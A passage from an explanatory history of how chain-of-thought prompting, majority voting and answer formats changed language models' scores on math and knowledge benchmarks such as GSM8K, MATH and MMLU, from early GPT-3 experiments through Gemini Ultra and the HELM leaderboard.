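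Repeatability is a weaker reason. Comparing probabilities involves no random sampling, but neither does greedy decoding. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" used greedy decoding, by setting the temperature to 0, when GPT-3 generated its answers. A written solution therefore need not vary much more between runs than a short answer.

### Early users ask GPT-3 for steps

Few people knew that prompting a model to work in steps could help. Reynolds and McDonell wrote in early 2021 that successful prompting techniques had spread mainly through blogs and social media, among users of OpenAI's service and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Their account dates from the time, but the people who designed the tests did not give this reason themselves.

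Users found that GPT-3 failed at simple arithmetic such as multiplication, but that they could often lead it to the right answer through a fictional dialogue in which a character worked in steps. Branwen dates this discovery to July 2020, after the release of GPT-3 and about two months before the MMLU paper. In one example on his page *GPT-3*, the character was Holo, a wolf girl from an anime series. Other users had the model guess an answer and check it.

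Zachary Robertson's post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020) documents one such attempt. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers recursively, by taking off the first number and repeating the procedure on the rest. He first asked the model how to do this. It explained the first step badly but recovered after further questions. He then ran two conversations, one to return the first item in the list and the other to keep a running total. The model could add small numbers but struggled with large ones, and a full run needed two retries. Robertson called it a toy example. A reader warned that the most impressive demonstrations of this kind would tend to be those where the human's work was hardest to see, but saw only a little of that here.

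Reynolds and McDonell wanted a procedure that didn't need a human, since nobody can guide a model by hand through thousands of test questions. They proposed fixed phrases that would work for many problems, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They also warned that a model must not give its answer too early, because the text after it would only justify that answer.

One of Reynolds and McDonell's illustrations defines f(x) = x × x and asks for f(f(3)). The inner function gives 9, so the correct answer is 9 × 9, or 81. The phrase in the prompt led GPT-3 to write out steps, as intended, but the model multiplied three 3s together and answered 27. They did not report accuracy with and without the phrase on a set of questions.

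The public evidence for the method in early 2021 was thus mostly anecdotal, and a benchmark designer who had read all of it might still have kept the old format. A more general argument on Branwen's page has held up better. He correctly argues that a failure with one prompt cannot show that a model lacks an ability, because another prompt might succeed. But evaluators cannot use this argument to decide which prompts to try or when to stop.

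### Experiments in which written steps help

Researchers had used written solutions well before GPT-3. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 algebra problems. Each had five answer options and a rationale, which explained in words and formulas how to reach the answer. They started from 34,202 exam-style problems and paid online workers to write new ones modeled on them.

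One problem is to find the probability that two cards drawn from a pack of 52 are both kings. The rationale counts 1,326 possible pairs of cards and 6 pairs of kings, then divides to get 1/221. The model in the paper was a small neural network of an older type than the transformer. It wrote rationales like this by choosing a sequence of instructions, each of which either output a word or performed an operation, such as counting the ways to choose 2 cards from 52. After the model marked the end of its rationale, the software allowed it to output only a letter from A to E, so its answer was easy to identify.

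The rationales mattered most during training. The training data contained no instructions, so the learning program had to search for sequences of instructions that would have produced the text. With only the final letter as a target, it would have to find a long sequence without any sign of whether its early steps were correct. The number 1,326 in the rationale gives it an earlier target that one operation can reach. Ling and colleagues report that their method failed without the rationales because there were too many possible sequences.

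The model got 36.4% of 250 test problems right, mostly ones that needed one or two operations. Three comparison models scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. They also wrote rationales but lacked the built-in arithmetic operations, so writing text before the answer was not enough by itself. The result supports using written steps to guide training, but it does not show whether a general language model would answer better if it wrote them.

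OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people. In the written solution, the four batches make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. Whenever a model in the paper's experiments wrote a calculation in a special notation, a calculator supplied the result.

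Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. The same kind of model trained to give only the final answer solved 5.2%. They mention this in two sentences, as a practical remark in a paper about something else.

The fourfold difference has more than one possible cause. The model that learned only from final answers saw far less text about how to solve problems. It presumably also got no help from the calculator, since it wrote no calculations. An experiment by Nye and colleagues bears on the first cause. They trained models to do long addition with written steps, then trained them further to give the sum immediately. The earlier training brought no significant benefit. In long addition, at least, learning from the steps was apparently not enough, and the model also had to write them when it answered.

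Nye and colleagues also found gains on other tasks. After training on 10,000 polynomials, a model with 8 billion parameters evaluated new ones correctly 31.8% of the time when it answered immediately and 50.7% when it worked out each term first. Another task was predicting the output of short computer programs, such as one that starts with 8 and doubles it twice in a loop. In the direct format, the model must produce 32 immediately. In the other format, it writes each line as it would run, with the current value of every variable, so it writes 16 before 32. After training on 400 such programs, a model with 137 billion parameters got 20% of new ones right immediately and 41.5% with the steps.

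### Why MATH and GSM8K disagree

By the end of 2021, one team had found that having models write out their solutions lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, and another had found that it quadrupled accuracy.

| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | GPT-3 family, 6 billion parameters |
| Problems | High school competitions | Grade school, two to eight steps |
| Training problems | 7,500, after millions of other exercises | About 7,500 |
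| Calculator | No | Yes |
| Comparison | One model, two cues | Two models, trained separately |
| Immediate answer | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Solution first | 5.3% | 20.6% |

The immediate answers were almost equally poor, although the GSM8K problems are much easier and the model tested on them was larger. The results differed when the models wrote solutions.

Branwen explains why written steps work with a simple calculation that also shows when they should fail. Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then pⁿ. With five steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right solves about 59% of problems, and one that gets 99% right solves about 95%.

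Now suppose that the same model gives the right answer with probability g when it has to answer immediately. Writing the steps helps only if

pⁿ > g

For GPT-2 on MATH, g was 6.9%. If a typical solution had five steps, the model would need to get each step right more than about 59% of the time for writing out the steps to help. With ten steps, it would need about 77%. Competition problems need steps that GPT-2 often got wrong. The steps in a GSM8K solution are additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, and the calculator computed the results, so the model mostly had to choose the right operation. The formula is crude, because steps are not independent and a wrong step does not always ruin the answer, as GPT-2's lucky 8 shows. But it fits the snowballing hypothesis, and Cobbe and colleagues observed that solutions that went off course quickly became unrecoverable.

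The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed. Nye and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by changing the training data while keeping the model and the test problems the same. They used programs written by people, each with three inputs, and counted a problem as solved only if the model predicted all three outputs correctly.

After training on 374 problems, the model solved 10.3% of test problems when it answered immediately and 5.1% when it wrote out steps. The team then added 17,000 model-generated programs with their correct outputs. Accuracy with written steps rose to 17.3%, while accuracy without them fell to 5.1%. Still more data raised accuracy with written steps to 26.6%. The initial disadvantage of written steps was partly due to strict scoring, which required the model to get every input for a problem right. When each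 input was scored separately, the model did slightly better with written steps from the start, by 24.6% to 22.0%, and clearly better after more training.

Model size probably mattered too. In experiments in 2022, small models gained little or nothing from writing out steps, so GPT-2 may have been too small to show a benefit in the MATH experiment.

### A forecast of 10³⁵ parameters

The four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9% on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that every tenfold increase in parameters would keep adding the same number of percentage points, and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%.

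A line through the smallest and largest models gives the same figure. The largest has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each tenfold increase adds

(6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀(15) ≈ 1.28 points

Going from 6.9% to 40% is a gain of 33.1 points, which would require about 26 tenfold increases in parameters. Starting from 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters, that is roughly 10³⁵.

A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored 40% on 20 problems, with an hour to do the calculations by hand. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% under the same conditions. But the forecast was based on scores from models that had to answer immediately.

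An estimate like this is extremely sensitive to small errors. On a test of 5,000 problems, an error of half a percentage point in either direction, or 25 problems, would not be unusual. If the largest model had scored 7.4% instead of 6.9%, the same calculation would give about 10²⁸ parameters. If it had scored 6.4%, the result would be about 10⁴⁹.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their forecast on existing trends, so they could not use it to estimate how much a new method would add. They used it to argue that progress on MATH would require new methods instead of just larger models. Cobbe and colleagues similarly estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, but they based this on models that did write out solutions. In the same paper, they had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model to pick the best one, which raised accuracy about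 as much as making the model 30 times larger. In 2022, Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, passed 40% on MATH by writing many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer.

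## 2022: chain-of-thought prompting raises the scores

In the 2021 experiments on GSM8K and MATH, researchers trained models on thousands of written solutions. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large enough model did not need this training. Eight solved problems in the prompt, with the steps written out, raised the accuracy of Google's largest model on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%.

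### Eight worked examples

The experiment compared two prompts that contained the same eight word problems and answers. One prompt also included a few sentences of reasoning before each answer, as in the example about Roger's tennis balls. Wei and colleagues wrote the reasoning by hand and used the same eight examples for four sets of math problems. A fifth set, AQuA, contains the multiple-choice algebra problems that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017. For this set, Wei and colleagues used four examples from its training data.

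They tested five families of models, ranging from 350 million to 540 billion parameters: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex (which was trained heavily on program code), and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. All the models used greedy decoding and had one attempt at each problem. The largest model in each family scored as follows on GSM8K.

| Model | Parameters | Immediate answer | Steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
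| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

PaLM narrowly beat the record of 55% that Cobbe and colleagues had set with a trained GPT-3 and a second model that picked its best solutions. Increasing the number of examples without reasoning from 8 to 16 brought no significant gain.

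The method also worked outside arithmetic. One task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". PaLM got 7.6% right when it answered immediately and about 99% when it first wrote down the last letter of each word. The names in the prompt's examples all had two words, but PaLM still got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right when it wrote out the steps. It got almost none of these longer names right when it answered immediately.

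Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA's solutions to GSM8K problems. Of the 50 with correct final answers, all but one or two had correct reasoning throughout. Of the 50 with wrong final answers, 46% were almost right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step, but grading only the final answer gives them no credit.

### Small models do worse with steps

Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and most of those with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored lower with chain-of-thought prompting than when they answered immediately. On GSM8K, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and a LaMDA model with 8 billion fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. Some small models repeated themselves or never gave an answer the grading program could read.

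In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter model converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and correctly answered 8.

In experiments by Wei and colleagues, written steps raised the GSM8K score of PaLM with 62 billion parameters from 9.6% to 29.9%. On MultiArith, a set of easier problems that still take several steps, PaLM with 8 billion parameters rose from 4.2% to 15.8%. Wei and colleagues still concluded that written steps help only in models with around 100 billion parameters. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) puts the start of the gains at about 60 billion.

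*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists chain-of-thought prompting among many abilities that appear only in models above a certain size. The paper points out that scoring only the final answer can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. In the earlier example of five-step solutions, a model that gets 50% of steps right solves about 3% of the problems, a model that gets 70% right solves 17%, and a model that gets 90% right solves 59%. The accuracy per step rises by 20 points each time, but the score rises first by 14 points and then by 42. Wei, Tay and colleagues consider this at best part of the explanation, because they saw similar jumps on tasks where the model only has to choose a category.

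They also warned that such thresholds are not fixed and that better training data might lower them. Training made a large difference in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which tested two versions of Codex and listed both as having 175 billion parameters. With the same worked examples, the older version scored 14.6% on GSM8K and the newer one 60.1%. By 2026 the threshold had fallen far below 100 billion. Qwen-2.5-7B, which gained 68 points from written reasoning in Kurtulush's experiments, has about 7 billion parameters.

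### Equations, dots and late explanations

A prompt with worked examples differs from a direct prompt in several ways. It leads the model to write an equation, makes the output longer, and contains more text about how to solve such problems. Wei and colleagues used ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method to see which ones matter, to test whether any of these differences could explain the gain by itself.

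In one variant, the examples had only an equation before the answer. In another, they had a row of dots instead, one for each character in the equation. In the third, the full reasoning came after the answer. The table shows the results for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters on GSM8K, MAWPS (a collection of mostly easier word problems), and a task of joining the last letters of two-word names.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
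|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% |

Writing only an equation produces about half of the gain on MAWPS, where many problems take only one or two steps and are easy to turn into a formula. It doesn't help on GSM8K, so the model apparently needs to write sentences to work out what to calculate. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA wrote only an equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points. This happens to equal 9, the correct total, but LaMDA miscalculated it as 6. When it wrote sentences, it worked out that Mike scored 4 × 1.25 = 5 points in the second period,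 then added 4 and 5.

The dots made almost no difference, so extra computation alone cannot explain these models' higher scores. But *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, 2026) found that two newer models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, carry out several steps of reasoning while they print dots or count.

When the reasoning comes after the answer, the prompt contains the same explanations as before. If the explanations helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, accuracy should have risen here too. It did not, which suggests that the model uses the steps it has written when it produces the answer.

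### Examples with bad logic

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) rewrote the worked examples so that their reasoning made no sense, to test whether the examples teach the model how to reason.

In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The proper solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The rewritten solution reaches the same correct answer through steps that don't support it. It starts from the 10 more chocolates that the sister has than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number with no basis in the problem, to get 39.

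The model was an instruction-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The original GPT-3, which is the same size but not instruction-tuned, had gained little from written steps in preliminary tests. On 800 GSM8K problems, the instruction-tuned model scored 15.4% with examples that gave only the answer, 48.5% with valid reasoning and 39.5% with invalid reasoning. Invalid reasoning thus raised the score by 24 points, compared with 33 for valid reasoning.

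When the model's final answer was correct, its own steps were almost always valid, despite the bad logic in the examples. Other changes to the examples lowered accuracy more. Scrambling the order of the steps reduced it to 23.1%. Using steps that were about different things and had different numbers from the question reduced it to 11.0%, below the score for direct examples. Wang, Min and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to reason in its original training, and that the examples mainly show it what form the output should take.

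GSM8K is only one kind of test, and critics objected that such findings rested on a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues repeated the experiment on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. One of their invalid examples, in a task about logical expressions, contains the argument that English does not permit multiple negatives. Averaged over all the tasks, invalid examples did nearly as well as valid ones and better than direct examples, although the order varied by task. The team had the resources to test only one model, Codex.

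While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published examples for at least three of the tasks already contained mistakes. One example gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123 instead of 183. Earlier researchers had used these prompts without noticing the mistakes and had still measured large gains.

### "Let's think step by step"

If the examples mainly set the form of the output, a model might not need them. Kojima, Gu and colleagues had shown this in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), before either study of invalid examples, by replacing the worked examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step."

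Without examples, nothing in the prompt shows the model how to present its final answer, so the method uses the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the sentence, and the model continues with its reasoning. The software then forms a second prompt by adding the reasoning and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the first. It takes the first number in the model's completion as the answer, so it would record 375 from "probably 375 and 376". For multiple-choice questions, the added words are "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and the software takes the first capital letter.

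On MultiArith, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 got 17.7% of problems right without the sentence and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 10.4% without the sentence and 40.7% with it. Prompts with eight examples scored 33.8% and 15.6% when the examples gave only the answers, and 93.0% and 48.7% when they included reasoning.

Kojima and colleagues then tried other phrases on MultiArith, including some that were misleading or irrelevant.

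| Phrase after the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

Reynolds and McDonell's phrase about splitting the problem into steps raised this newer model's score by 54 points. None of the phrases contains information about arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems.

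*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search that found a better prompt than any in the table. The new prompt, a longer instruction to work in steps "to be sure we have the right answer", raised the same model's score on MultiArith to 82.0%.

### Voting over many solutions

Greedy decoding produces a single solution, and one bad step can ruin it. In March 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed sampling many solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency, but it is now usually called majority voting.

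In one GSM8K problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he travels between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled solution, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got the correct answer, 25. In another, it calculated that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

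Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten sampled solutions to this problem end as follows.

| Final answer | Solutions |
|---|---|
| 25 | 4 |
| 40 | 3 |
| 45 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

The vote selects 25, although six of the ten solutions are wrong. The correct answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. It often wins because different correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

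More formally, let q be the question, r a chain of reasoning and a final answer a. The probability that a sampled solution ends in a is the sum over all the chains that could lead there:

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r, a | q)

Greedy decoding follows only one chain of reasoning, regardless of the answers other chains would reach. Voting over sampled chains estimates which answer has the highest total probability across chains. If the shares in the table were the model's true probabilities, a single sample would be right 40% of the time. A vote over 40 samples would select the correct answer, 25, about three times in four, and a vote over 400 would do so about 99% of the time. If the incorrect answer, 40, were the most probable instead, taking more samples would make the vote more likely to select it.

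With 40 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.7, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples usually bring most of the improvement. Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned higher probabilities, but this made almost no difference, because right and wrong solutions had similar probabilities. The share of solutions that agreed was a better guide to correctness, since the model's answers were right more often on problems where more solutions agreed.

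Voting also helped on some tasks where written reasoning had lowered accuracy. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% with direct answers, 79.1% with one chain of thought and 86.3% with a vote over 40 chains. The comparison is uneven because the direct method had only one attempt. But voting over direct answers would not change much when the answer is a single token, because the most common token in a large sample is the most probable one, which greedy decoding already picks.

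### Minerva changes the training as well

The next large gain on MATH came from combining written solutions, voting and new training. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), a Google team trained PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematical notation, which they had cleaned in a way that kept the formulas intact. This extra training used 26 billion tokens for the largest version of the resulting model, Minerva.

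The prompt for MATH contained four worked solutions, and a program graded only the final answer. The models with 540 billion parameters scored as follows.

| Model and method | MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM, one solution | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one solution | 33.6% |
| Minerva, vote over 64 solutions | 50.3% |

The rise from GPT-2's 6.9%, the best score published before this, did not come entirely from letting models reason. PaLM was more than 300 times as large as GPT-2, but without the extra training it scored only 8.8%. The training then added about 25 points and the vote another 17. The written steps were probably necessary for both gains, since they let the model apply what it had learned and provided different solutions to count in the vote.

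### Tasks that gain little

Chain-of-thought prompting helps little when a problem has only one step. On SingleOp, the part of MAWPS whose problems need a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with and without it. PaLM had little room to improve, but LaMDA had much more and rose only from 73.2% to 76.2%. On MultiArith, a part of MAWPS whose problems take several steps, the same LaMDA model rose from 7.6% to 44.9%.

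Reasoning can also make it harder for a model to choose a single option. Kojima and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model gave the expected answer, exercise, when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it listed exercise, diet and sleep, and then chose three of the five options.

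*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) found no overall improvement from chain-of-thought prompting on abstract reasoning tests, in which a model must find a rule from a few examples and apply it. In one test, the model sees four lists of numbers, each with a changed version, and must work out the change, such as swapping the first two numbers with the next two. GPT-4 scored 51.4% when it answered immediately and 47.6% with chain-of-thought prompting. On a text version of a visual puzzle test, in which it had to choose the next figure in a sequence, its score fell from 69.7% to 59.6%. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo improved on some of the tests.

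One possible reason is that written steps help a model carry out a procedure, while these tests require it to find one. Gendron and colleagues similarly blame a failure to recognize new patterns, and conclude that the models were not yet capable of sound abstract reasoning. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun (2025) also found that models did poorly without further training on such tests, but argued from additional experiments that such a strong conclusion needs more nuance.

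### One model, six scores

By the end of 2022, researchers had published at least six GSM8K scores for the same model, the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

| Examples in the prompt | Written reasoning | Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1 | 12.5% |
| Eight | No | 1 | 17.9% |
| None | Yes | 1 | 43.0% |
| Eight | Yes | 1 | 56.9% |
| None | Yes | 40, with a vote | 69.2% |
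| Eight | Yes | 40, with a vote | 74.4% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that direct prompting gives "only … a lower bound" on what a model can do. The 17.9% score correctly measured how often PaLM, given eight examples, could answer immediately, but it was a poor measure of how many of the problems PaLM could solve. The 74.4% score is also only a lower bound, since another prompt might do better.

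Direct scores can also hide differences between models. On the algebra benchmark AQuA, where guessing gives 20%, LaMDA scored 25.5% and GPT-3 24.8% with direct answers. With chain-of-thought prompting, LaMDA fell to 20.6% and GPT-3 rose to 35.8%.

The measured benefit of written reasoning can depend on how the evaluator asks for the answer. Kojima and colleagues tested GPT-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. With their usual cue for a yes-or-no answer, the model scored 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it. The first score is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so many of those replies were probably in the wrong format. With the cue "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. Reasoning therefore seems to raise the score by 42 points with the first cue and lower it by 2 with the second.

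Whether a prompt works can depend on who writes it. In a preliminary experiment, Wei and colleagues wanted models to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried and failed to write worked examples that got the models to do this, but a third wrote a set that made the models do it perfectly.

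## 2023 to mid-2024: direct and reasoned scores are reported side by side

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, usually showed its work on math problems without being asked, so evaluators who wanted only the answer had to tell it not to explain. In *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)*, Shakarian, Koyyalamudi and colleagues (2023) tested it both ways on DRAW-1K, a set of 1,000 algebra word problems. ChatGPT failed on 84% of the problems when it had to give only the answer, and on 20% when it could show its work.

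Over the next year and a half, developers and independent testers published both direct and reasoned scores, often in the same table. They had no common rule for which to use.

### ChatGPT with and without its work

The team tested ChatGPT on DRAW-1K three times. In January 2023 they told it to return only the final numbers, with no work or explanation. In mid-February they repeated the test with a longer version of this instruction, because the original had started to produce erratic replies. They then ran the test without the instruction, and ChatGPT showed its work.

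| Response | January, answer only | February, answer only | February, work shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values correct | 135 | 134 | 513 |
| Some values correct | 25 | 26 | 287 |
| No values correct | 831 | 830 | 186 |
| "No solution" | 9 | 10 | 14 |

The failure rates of 84% and 20% cover only the last two rows. Many of the problems ask for two numbers, and a reply with one of them right does not count as a failure. Counting a reply as a failure unless every value is right, ChatGPT failed on about 87% of the problems when it didn't show its work and 49% when it did. The gap is smaller by this standard but still large.

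OpenAI announced an improvement to ChatGPT's mathematics on January 30, between the first two runs, but the direct scores hardly changed. The run in which ChatGPT showed its work used ChatGPT Plus, a paid version that people believed at the time to contain the same model. The versions may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain much of the difference in scores.

In one problem, a whole number is three times another, and adding 20 to the smaller gives 6 more than the larger. The numbers are 21 and 7. ChatGPT set up the right equations and simplified them correctly, then made an algebra mistake and answered 42 and 14. Writing out the steps did not prevent errors in long calculations, either. In all three runs, the failure rate rose roughly in a straight line with the number of additions and subtractions a problem needed.

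Shakarian and colleagues compared ChatGPT with EPT, a system built for word problems. EPT had a reported accuracy of 59%. ChatGPT fully solved 13% of the problems in the first two runs, and those results alone would have ranked it far below EPT. When it showed its work, ChatGPT solved 51%.

### OpenAI scores GPT-4 in several ways

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) contains both direct and reasoned scores for GPT-4. On MMLU, the model was given five solved questions before choosing a letter, and it scored 86.4%. ARC used the same format with 25 examples. On GSM8K, the five examples included written reasoning, and GPT-4 scored 92.0%.

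The GPT-4 report lists 57.1% for the older GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, labeled only as "5-shot", so a reader cannot tell from the table whether that model reasoned before answering. It probably did, since the instruction-tuned GPT-3 that Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022 came near that score only with reasoned examples. If GPT-3.5 had to answer immediately, the comparison with GPT-4 would be badly uneven. OpenAI had also included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's training data, and advised readers to treat GPT-4's 92.0% as something between a few-shot score and the score of a model trained for the test.

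OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on exams written for people, such as the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take for college credit. For most multiple-choice sections, the prompt included sample questions with answers and explanations. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation, sampled at a temperature of 0.3, before giving a letter. It could therefore reason before answering AP Chemistry questions, but not before answering MMLU's college chemistry questions. OpenAI describes the MMLU format as close to "how a human would solve such a problem", but Reynolds and McDonell had objected to that comparison in 2021.

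Letting the model write explanations caused small technical problems. A bug cut off long responses on two mathematics competitions, so the team reran both. In some runs the software took the answer letter from the explanation, and in others it prompted the model for the letter afterwards. The team noticed this mismatch only after the evaluation and believed it made little difference.

The GPT-4 Technical Report used log-likelihood scoring for MMLU translated into other languages. This suited GPT-4's base model better than the chat version. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a letter a probability of 70%, the letter was right about 70% of the time. Further training for chat made calibration much worse but left average accuracy on the exams almost unchanged, at 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

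### Gemini Ultra's 90%

In December 2023, Google announced that its new model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04% on MMLU, making it the first model to exceed the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. Google's *Gemini* (2023) gives the previous record as 86.4%, which GPT-4 set by answering immediately with a letter after being shown five examples. Gemini Ultra used a more elaborate method, which Google called uncertainty-routed chain of thought.

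The method combines majority voting with a direct answer.

1. Before the test, choose a threshold for the model by trying different values on a separate set of validation questions.
2. For each test question, sample 32 chains of thought and record the final answer of each.
3. Find the most common answer and the share of the 32 chains that reached it.
4. If the share is above the threshold, give that answer.
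5. Otherwise, ignore all 32 chains and give the answer the model produces by greedy decoding without any reasoning.

In symbols, let s(a) be the share of chains that end in answer a, let a* be the answer with the largest share, and let θ be the threshold. The model's answer is

a* if s(a*) > θ, and otherwise the a with the highest P(a | q).

Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 25 of the 32 chains end in C, the share is 78% and the method returns C. If 14 end in B, 10 in D, 5 in A and 3 in C, the largest share is only 44%. The method then uses the model's immediate answer, which might be D even though B was the most common answer among the chains. Google reasoned that when a model's chains disagree this much, they may do more harm than good.

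The same report contains scores that allow a fairer comparison.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, as listed in the main results | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Immediate answer, in Google's comparison of methods | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote over 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Vote over 32 chains with the confidence rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

OpenAI reported the 86.4% figure, and Google measured the other GPT-4 scores through OpenAI's public service, which may have offered a different version of the model. GPT-4 leads in the first three rows, though barely in the second. Gemini Ultra leads only with the confidence rule, by less than 3 points.

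Google set the threshold separately for each model and did not use test questions to do it, so the rule is not a trick. For GPT-4 it added nothing to a plain vote. For Gemini Ultra it added 5 points, which reveals something about the two methods it combines. Let b be the percentage of questions on which only the immediate answer is right, and c the percentage on which only the vote is right. The vote scored one point higher overall, so

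c − b = 85.0 − 84.0 = 1

The rule always picks either the direct answer or the reasoned one, so it cannot be right when both are wrong. Its score therefore cannot exceed the direct score of 84.0 plus the percentage of questions that only the reasoned answer gets right. Since the rule scored 90.0, that percentage must be at least 6. Reasoning seems to raise Gemini Ultra's score by only one point, so there must be at least another 5% of questions that only the direct answer gets right. Reasoning therefore changed whether the answer was right on at least 11% of the questions, and on nearly half of those it may have made a right answer wrong.

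Other rows of Google's results also mix methods. On GSM8K, Gemini Ultra's 94.4% came from a vote over 32 solutions, while GPT-4's 92.0% did not. On MATH, where both models were given four examples, Gemini Ultra scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 52.9%. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Gemini Ultra scored 62.4% with a vote, but it would have beaten GPT-4's 56.8% without one, since it scored 59.4% from single attempts.

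### Stanford returns to the single letter

In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang criticized a Google blog post for comparing Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with GPT-4's five-example score. They also objected that developers often published too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the tests, and sometimes tested private versions of their models. In response, they published a leaderboard in May 2024 on which every model answered all of MMLU under the same conditions, with every prompt and reply public.

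The conditions were close to those of 2020. The prompt included five solved examples, and the model answered immediately with a letter. The only large change was that the software read the letter from generated text instead of comparing probabilities, because services such as Anthropic's for Claude 3 did not provide them.

| Model | Developer's score | HELM score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% |
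| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% |
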